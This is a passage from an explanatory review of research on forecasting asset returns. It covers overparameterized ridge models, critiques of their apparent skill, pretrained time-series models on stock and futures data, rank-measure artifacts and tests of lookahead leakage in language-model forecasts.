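The best real-time results come from short-term government bonds. When Ghysels and colleagues combined the real-time factor with a factor built from professional forecasters' surveys, squared errors for two-year bonds fell by 8% relative to the yield spreads alone. Surveys are available immediately and nobody revises them. It seems reasonable that bonds would benefit most, since central banks set short-term interest rates partly in response to the same economic figures. But the forecasts cover only twelve separate one-year periods, and the same combination raised squared errors by 3% for five-year bonds.

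In the stock market, averaging many one-variable forecasts has reduced the squared error of monthly predictions by less than 1% over long periods, and Denk and Löffler's results suggest that even this gain has disappeared. For currencies, Engel and Wu's twelve financial measures did not improve forecasts one month ahead. However, Ghysels and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Molodtsova, Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and Papell that found the dollar–mark rate predictable with real-time data but not with revised data. This is the opposite of the bond result, and it makes sense if traders react to the figures available at the time.

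## Do machine learning and pretrained models escape these limits?

Most of the regressions described so far assume that each variable has the same effect on the price regardless of the other variables. Suppose instead that cheap shares do well when interest rates are falling and badly when they are rising, while expensive shares do the opposite. If all four combinations are equally common, average returns are the same for cheap and expensive shares, and the same whether rates are falling or rising. An ordinary regression on both variables will therefore show no effect from either. A decision tree, a machine-learning method that sorts past months into groups and forecasts each group's average return, could find the pattern.

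But the number of groups grows quickly with each added variable. Ten variables, each either high or low, give 1,024 combinations, and fifty years contain only 600 months. A tree also has nothing to average for a combination that has never occurred, as in 2022, when real yields jumped while central banks were buying gold heavily.

### Thousands of coefficients from twelve months

In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022) argued that forecasters should use the largest model they can compute, even if it has far more coefficients than there are observations. They proved that, under certain assumptions, larger models forecast better when nobody knows the true form of the relation between the predictors and returns. They also tested the idea on the American stock market.

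They started with 15 standard predictors, mostly from Welch and Goyal's study. To create a new variable, or feature, they multiplied each predictor by a random number, added up the results and took the sine or cosine of the total. They repeated this with new random numbers to make thousands of features. The features contain no new information, but a weighted sum of enough of them can approximate almost any smooth relation between the predictors and next month's return. The largest model had 12,000 features and used only 12 months of data at a time.

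Least squares has no single answer here, because infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the 12 months perfectly. Ridge regression chooses one set by minimizing

average squared error + z × (sum of squared coefficients),

where a larger z shrinks the coefficients towards zero. When z is almost zero, the model fits the 12 months exactly, using the smallest coefficients that can do so.

A hypothetical investor then held stocks in proportion to each month's forecast. In data for 1926 to 2020, this strategy's annual Sharpe ratio beat that of holding the market by up to about 0.47, with a t-statistic near 3. The investor also sold stocks ahead of 14 of the 15 recessions. Yet the out-of-sample R² was well below zero for most versions of the model.

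Forecasts can have a negative R² and still produce a good Sharpe ratio. Suppose a signal explains 0.5% of the variance of returns, but the forecasts based on it are ten times too large. Their R² is about −40%. An investor who bets in proportion to them gets the same Sharpe ratio as with correctly scaled forecasts, because making every bet ten times as large multiplies both the average gain and the risk by ten.

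### Why the extra features do so little harm

In an earlier example, 131 useless predictors more than doubled the squared error of a forecast based on 240 months. The error rises sharply as the number of predictors approaches the number of months, then falls again past that point, a pattern called double descent. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, use a formula for the case where every predictor is useless. With P predictors, T months and almost no shrinkage, the squared error rises by roughly T/(P − T) times the shock variance.

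| Useless features, 12 months of data | Rise in squared error |
|---|---|
| 18 | 200% |
| 24 | 100% |
| 120 | 11% |
| 1,200 | 1% |
| 12,000 | 0.1% |

A model with thousands of features can fit past data with very small coefficients, and its forecasts stay close to an average. Its error therefore falls as it grows, even when the data contain no predictive pattern, so a falling error is not evidence that the model has found one.

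The number of coefficients also overstates how flexible such a model is. Flexibility can instead be measured by the effective number of coefficients, which depends on how strongly the fitted values respond to the data. When Guo and colleagues used recent data to choose the amount of shrinkage, the 12,000 features typically amounted to about 2.5 effective coefficients. In 48% of months, the procedure selected the strongest shrinkage available. *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025) uses only 600 features with 12 months of data, on the grounds that the benefits of complexity fade beyond about 50 features per observation.

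### The critics' simple timing rule

Most of the 15 predictors move slowly, and economists usually think it takes decades of data to learn anything from them. In *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, Nagel (2025) therefore asked how a model could learn from them with only 12 months of data, and concluded that it doesn't.

He showed that when features outnumber months, the forecast is a weighted average of the returns in the estimation window. Each month's weight depends on how similar its predictors were to today's. Apart from some adjustments, the similarity is exp(−2d²), where d is the distance between the two sets of values. Because the predictors move slowly, the most similar month is usually the latest. If d² is 0.5 for last month and 2 for a month last winter, their similarities are 0.37 and 0.02. If the predictors become twice as volatile, each d² quadruples, and the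 similarities fall to 0.02 and nearly zero.

So the investor buys more stocks after recent gains, a strategy known as momentum, and makes smaller bets when the predictors are volatile. This would also explain the success before recessions, since rising volatility is enough to make the investor sell.

Nagel tested this explanation by altering the historical returns so that losses tended to follow gains. The method kept betting on momentum, although it should have stopped if it were learning from the data, and it did worse than its exposure to the market would explain. He also scrambled the predictors, which removed most of their information but kept their slow movement and changes in volatility. The method then performed almost as well as with the real predictors.

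Guo and colleagues compared the model with an even simpler rule, which forecasts next month's return as the average of the last 12 monthly returns. The table shows the Sharpe ratios.

| Strategy | 1931–1974 | 1975–2020 | 1931–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the market | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Average of the last 12 months | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| 12,000 features, almost no shrinkage | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
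| 12,000 features, shrinkage preferred by Kelly and colleagues | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The large model did about as well as the 12-month average in both periods, and since 1975 both have done worse than holding the market. Some of this similarity comes from the model's design. Guo and colleagues included a constant term, which the original study did not, and strong shrinkage forces any model with a constant towards the average of its estimation window. But even with almost no shrinkage, the returns from trading on the two forecasts had a correlation of 0.86. Guo and colleagues also ran 100 versions of the model with predictor values taken from randomly chosen other dates. About two-thirds of these versions had a higher Sharpe ratio than the model with correctly dated predictors.

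Malamud and Kelly (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, replied that the criticisms have little bearing on their theory or findings. They distinguish between a model's nominal and effective complexity and discuss how large models learn from small samples. According to Guo and colleagues, they also argue that the volatility of the predictors describes the strategy better than momentum does. Another critic, Buncic, found that larger models lose their advantage if the forecasts from different random draws are averaged before scoring. Nagel reports that Malamud and Kelly responded that averaging many small models in effect creates a large one.

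The theory survives because it describes what large models can do when there is a relation to learn, and 12 months of stock returns can't refute that. The stock market results are harder to defend as evidence of learning. If the model follows a momentum strategy even when the data contain the opposite pattern, its success in the real data depended on momentum having worked, which it did mostly before 1975.

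### Predictability that nobody can learn

A model can also forecast badly because it has too little data to learn a real relation. Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, tried to calculate how much predictability models miss for this reason.

Suppose the outcome is a predictable part plus a shock with variance σ². A ridge regression's forecast is a weighted sum of past outcomes, so it also contains past shocks. If L is the sum of the squared weights, averaged over all the forecasts, these old shocks add Lσ² to the average squared error. The total is therefore at least (1 + L)σ². Dividing by the variance of the outcome and rearranging gives

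true R² ≥ (out-of-sample R² + L) / (1 + L).

If L is 2 and the data contain no predictable pattern, a model should have an R² of about −200%. If its R² is −170% instead, the true R² is at least (−1.7 + 2)/3, or 10%.

Chen and colleagues estimate that the true R² for monthly American stock returns is 20% or more, although the best models achieve only 1% to 2%. By Campbell and Thompson's formula, an investor who could use an R² of 20% would multiply their expected excess return by about 22. The estimate can be consistent with nobody earning such returns because, Chen and colleagues argue, nobody has enough data to learn the relation and profit from it. But until somebody finds a better method, a forecaster can't tell this kind of predictability from noise.

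The estimate is fragile. Bryzgalova (2026), in a discussion of *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, pointed out that L is typically between 100% and 300%, so the bound depends on a small difference between two large numbers. In the example, an R² of −180% instead of −170% would have lowered the bound from 10% to 6.7%. The bound also depends on the type of random feature used. For stock returns, one type gives a bound of 19% and another gives 9%.

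Bryzgalova also objected that the bounds apply to heavily processed data. Chen and colleagues standardized each series, cut off extreme values and removed whatever the previous month's value could predict. Their bound for the dividend-price ratio is 33%, but only about 4% of the ratio's variance is left after the last step, so the bound covers little more than 1% of the original variance. That step matters less for stock returns, which depend very little on the previous month's return. But cutting off extreme values still affects returns in months such as October 1987 and October 2008, when they may have been more predictable than usual.

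The formula also assumes that the shocks have constant variance and are unrelated to the predictors. Real shocks are larger in turbulent times, and several of the predictors reflect that turbulence. When the formula's result is a small difference between large numbers, even a modest violation of these assumptions could change it a lot.

### Models trained on other series

If one market's history is too short to train a model, the model might learn from other data first. A pretrained time-series model is a large neural network trained in advance on a huge collection of series from many fields. The user supplies the recent history of a new series and gets a forecast without estimating any coefficients.

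Amazon's Chronos divides a series by its average absolute value and rounds each result to one of a fixed set of levels. It then calculates a probability for each level the next value could take, as a language model does for the next word. Google's TimesFM skips the rounding, groups consecutive values into blocks, and forecasts the next block directly. Such models can pick up trends and seasonal patterns that many series share, but daily stock returns have little of either.

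Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025), in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, tested both models on daily stock returns in excess of the safe interest rate, using data from 94 countries and regions over 34 years. In the main American test, from 2001 to 2023, they forecast every stock's next-day return, then bought the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts and sold short the tenth with the lowest.

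The table compares Chronos with CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. Fine-tuning means continuing to train the public model on financial data. The R² uses a forecast of zero as its baseline. The last two columns use 512 days of past returns and exclude trading costs.

| Model | R², 5 days of past returns | R², 512 days | Annual return | Sharpe ratio |
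|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | −0.25% | −0.03% | 47.0% | 6.39 |
| Chronos, untuned | −46.86% | −1.37% | 20.2% | 2.92 |
| Chronos, fine-tuned | −17.02% | −1.89% | about 0% | 0.07 at most |

No model in the table beat a forecast of zero, yet two of the portfolios made large gains on paper. This can happen because a model can rank stocks usefully while getting the size of their returns wrong. The gains depend on very low trading costs. The CatBoost portfolio earned about 0.19% a day, but investors would have had to replace many of its stocks daily. With trading costs of 0.2%, some versions in the study's cost tables stayed profitable, but at 0.4% they all lost money. Because the test ranks stocks against each other, it provides little evidence about whether these models can forecast the market as a whole.

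Pretraining on financial data did help. A Chronos model that Rahimikia and colleagues trained from scratch on stock returns reached a Sharpe ratio of 5.42. A TimesFM model trained on global returns and company characteristics reached 7.62, higher than CatBoost. Adding artificial series to the training data helped about as much as adding the company characteristics, so the amount and variety of data seem to matter too, not only their financial content. But the 7.62 result came from one of many versions, and the advantage was not consistent across them.

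*Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin, 2026) compares six pretrained models with five neural networks trained only on the stock being forecast. Each model uses a single stock's history to forecast returns for the next 20 trading days. The ten tasks cover five large American stocks, with ordinary and logarithmic returns forecast separately for each.

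Pretrained models did best on eight of the ten tasks, but they improved on the no-change forecast, which predicts a return of zero, by only about a tenth of a per cent. With six models and five stocks, there were 30 pairs, and the improvement was significant for only two, Chronos on Amazon and Moirai 2.0 on Google. One or two pairs would be significant at the 5% level by chance. A pretrained model may still save work for someone who would otherwise train a network for each stock.

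### A preregistered test on index futures

A researcher who can choose among many models, horizons and ways of preparing the data can easily find one combination that seems to work. Upadhyay (2026), in *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?*, guarded against this by fixing the analysis plan before opening the test data. He logged the plan himself, which is a weaker safeguard than filing it with an outside registry.

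He gave five pretrained models the last 400 minutes of prices for futures on two American stock indices, the Nasdaq-100 and the S&P 500. The models forecast returns over the next 5 to 120 minutes. Combining the models and indices with four horizons and four ways of preparing the data gave 160 combinations. A combination counted as a success if the model's average absolute error was at least 0.5% smaller than that of the no-change forecast and the difference was statistically significant.

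In test data from January 2025 to spring 2026, none of the 160 combinations succeeded, and the best had an error 0.7% larger than the no-change forecast's. In a second test on September and October 2026, none of 120 combinations succeeded either. When Upadhyay gave each past one-minute return a random sign, the models forecast moves of about the same size as before, although there was no direction to predict.

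He also tested whether the models could find a pattern planted in artificial data, where each one-minute move had an 80% chance of going in the same direction as the last. At five minutes, the models' errors were mostly 2% to 5% smaller than the no-change forecast's, compared with 7% to 9% for a forecaster who knew the rule. At 30 minutes, the two models he tested did worse than the no-change forecast. If moves repeated less than about 60% of the time, even a forecaster who knew the rule rarely passed the test, so it could have missed small patterns in the real data.

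### How a rank measure can show skill on a random walk

Some common measures made the same forecasts look good. One is the correlation between the ranking of a day's forecasts and the ranking of the returns that followed. Upadhyay averaged this correlation over many days in his development data. Kronos, a model pretrained on financial data, scored 0.19 at 30 minutes, while a trivial rule that always predicted the price would move back to its average over the last 400 minutes scored 0.35.

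Neither score shows any skill. To see why, suppose the price moves up or down by 1 at random twice a day. Before each move, a forecaster issues a forecast that is higher when the price is lower.

| First move | Second move | Higher forecast | Higher return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | First | Tie |
| Up | Down | First | First |
| Down | Up | Second | Second |
| Down | Down | Second | Tie |

The ranking is right on half of the days and never wrong, although every move is a coin toss. If the first move is up, the second forecast starts from a higher price and is always lower than the first, so the first return helps determine how its own forecast ranks. Nobody could trade on this, because the second price is still unknown at the time of the first forecast.

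Upadhyay derived a formula for this effect and tested how much it mattered in the real data by giving every one-minute return a random sign. The trivial rule still scored 0.33, about 95% of its original score. When he ranked the forecasts from all days together, Kronos's correlation was slightly negative.

One model's volatility forecasts also beat a standard benchmark at five minutes, but they were worse than forecasts made using only the weighted average of recent squared returns already included in the model's input.

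### When the training data include the test period

A pretrained model may have another advantage in tests that it won't have in real use. If its training data run to 2024, a test on 2015 isn't out of sample, even if the user gives the model only data from before 2015. Even a little leakage can greatly improve the test result. Suppose a model with no skill reproduces the actual return in one month out of fifty and forecasts zero in the rest. Its R² will be about 2%, four times the 0.5% that would be useful to an investor. The effect could be larger if the leaked months include famous crashes, because these account for much of the variance.

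Rahimikia and colleagues avoided this leakage in their own financial models by training a new one for each year, using only data from before that year. They couldn't do so for the public versions of Chronos and TimesFM. Any leakage should have improved the untuned models' results, which makes their poor performance more convincing. Upadhyay compared errors from before and after the end of the models' training data and found no sign of leakage. For Chronos at 30 minutes, errors were 8.6% larger than those of the no-change forecast before that date and 8.4% larger after it.

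Leakage is a greater concern with language models, which learn from news reports and economic histories. Researchers often ask a model to forecast from a past date and tell it to ignore anything that happened later. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) checked whether that instruction works.

In one of their examples, the model is told that it is May 2005, the Federal Reserve's interest rate is 3%, the economy has grown by 3.6% and inflation is 3.5%. It must forecast the interest rate a year ahead without using knowledge from after May 2002. A second request has the same figures and cutoff but gives the date as February 2030. A model that follows the instruction has the same information in both cases, so its forecasts should be the same apart from random variation.

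Eliseev and Seleznev asked three language models, Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, for forecasts of interest rates, inflation and growth for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, collecting 100 answers to each request. All three models gave significantly different forecasts for the real and fake dates.

A second test moved the cutoff to the supposed date of the forecast, so that a model could legitimately use what it knew about the economy in 2005. It has no such knowledge for 2030. If that knowledge changes the forecasts, the model's record on past dates may overstate its future accuracy, even without leakage. All three models failed this test too, but because they had also failed the first, the result can't separate the effect of this knowledge from leakage.

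A model might also react to the year 2030 for an unrelated reason. Eliseev and Seleznev checked for this by changing only the forecast date while keeping the cutoff near the models' release, and mostly found much smaller differences. Their tests don't measure how much leakage improves a model's apparent accuracy, and the three models date from 2025. Testing a model only on events after its release avoids leakage but leaves few observations.

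### Searching the past for similar days

Stevanović's forecasts of 2021 inflation improved when he used data from the 1970s instead of the whole sample. In *History Rhymes*, Khanna, Berger and colleagues (2025) tried to automate this kind of choice by searching for past days with similar news and economic conditions.

The method converts the previous day's headlines into a list of numbers that represents their meaning. It adds inflation, unemployment, GDP and the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, allowing for publication delays. It then finds the five most similar days between 2007 and 2023. A simple model combines the average news of those five days with recent prices and trading volume to forecast whether the stock will open higher the next day. The model doesn't directly use how prices moved after each of those days, even though a forecaster would most want to know that.

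Khanna and colleagues trained the model on the S&P 500 and tested it on Apple and Exxon Mobil stock in 2024. It got the direction right 45% of the time for Apple and 51% for Exxon. Always predicting a fall would have been right 57% of the time for Apple, and always predicting a rise would have been right 54% of the time for Exxon.

They emphasize trading results instead, and describe the method as the only one with positive results. For Apple, it had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, while the four alternatives had negative ratios. For Exxon, its ratio was 0.61, but all four alternatives also had positive ratios, and three were higher, up to 2.65. A Sharpe ratio estimated from one year of returns has a standard error of about 1, so these differences could easily be due to chance. The results also exclude trading costs.

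Economic conditions seem to have had almost no influence on which days the method chose. In the nine matches Khanna and colleagues published, adding the economic data changed the similarity score by at most 0.0005. The method matched 18 January 2024 to two days from the summer of 2018 and one from January 2020, and it matched 20 February to the same three. When the researchers plotted the data, the days from 2024 lay well apart from all the earlier ones. The search still returned five days for each 2024 day because it always picks the nearest days, however different they are.
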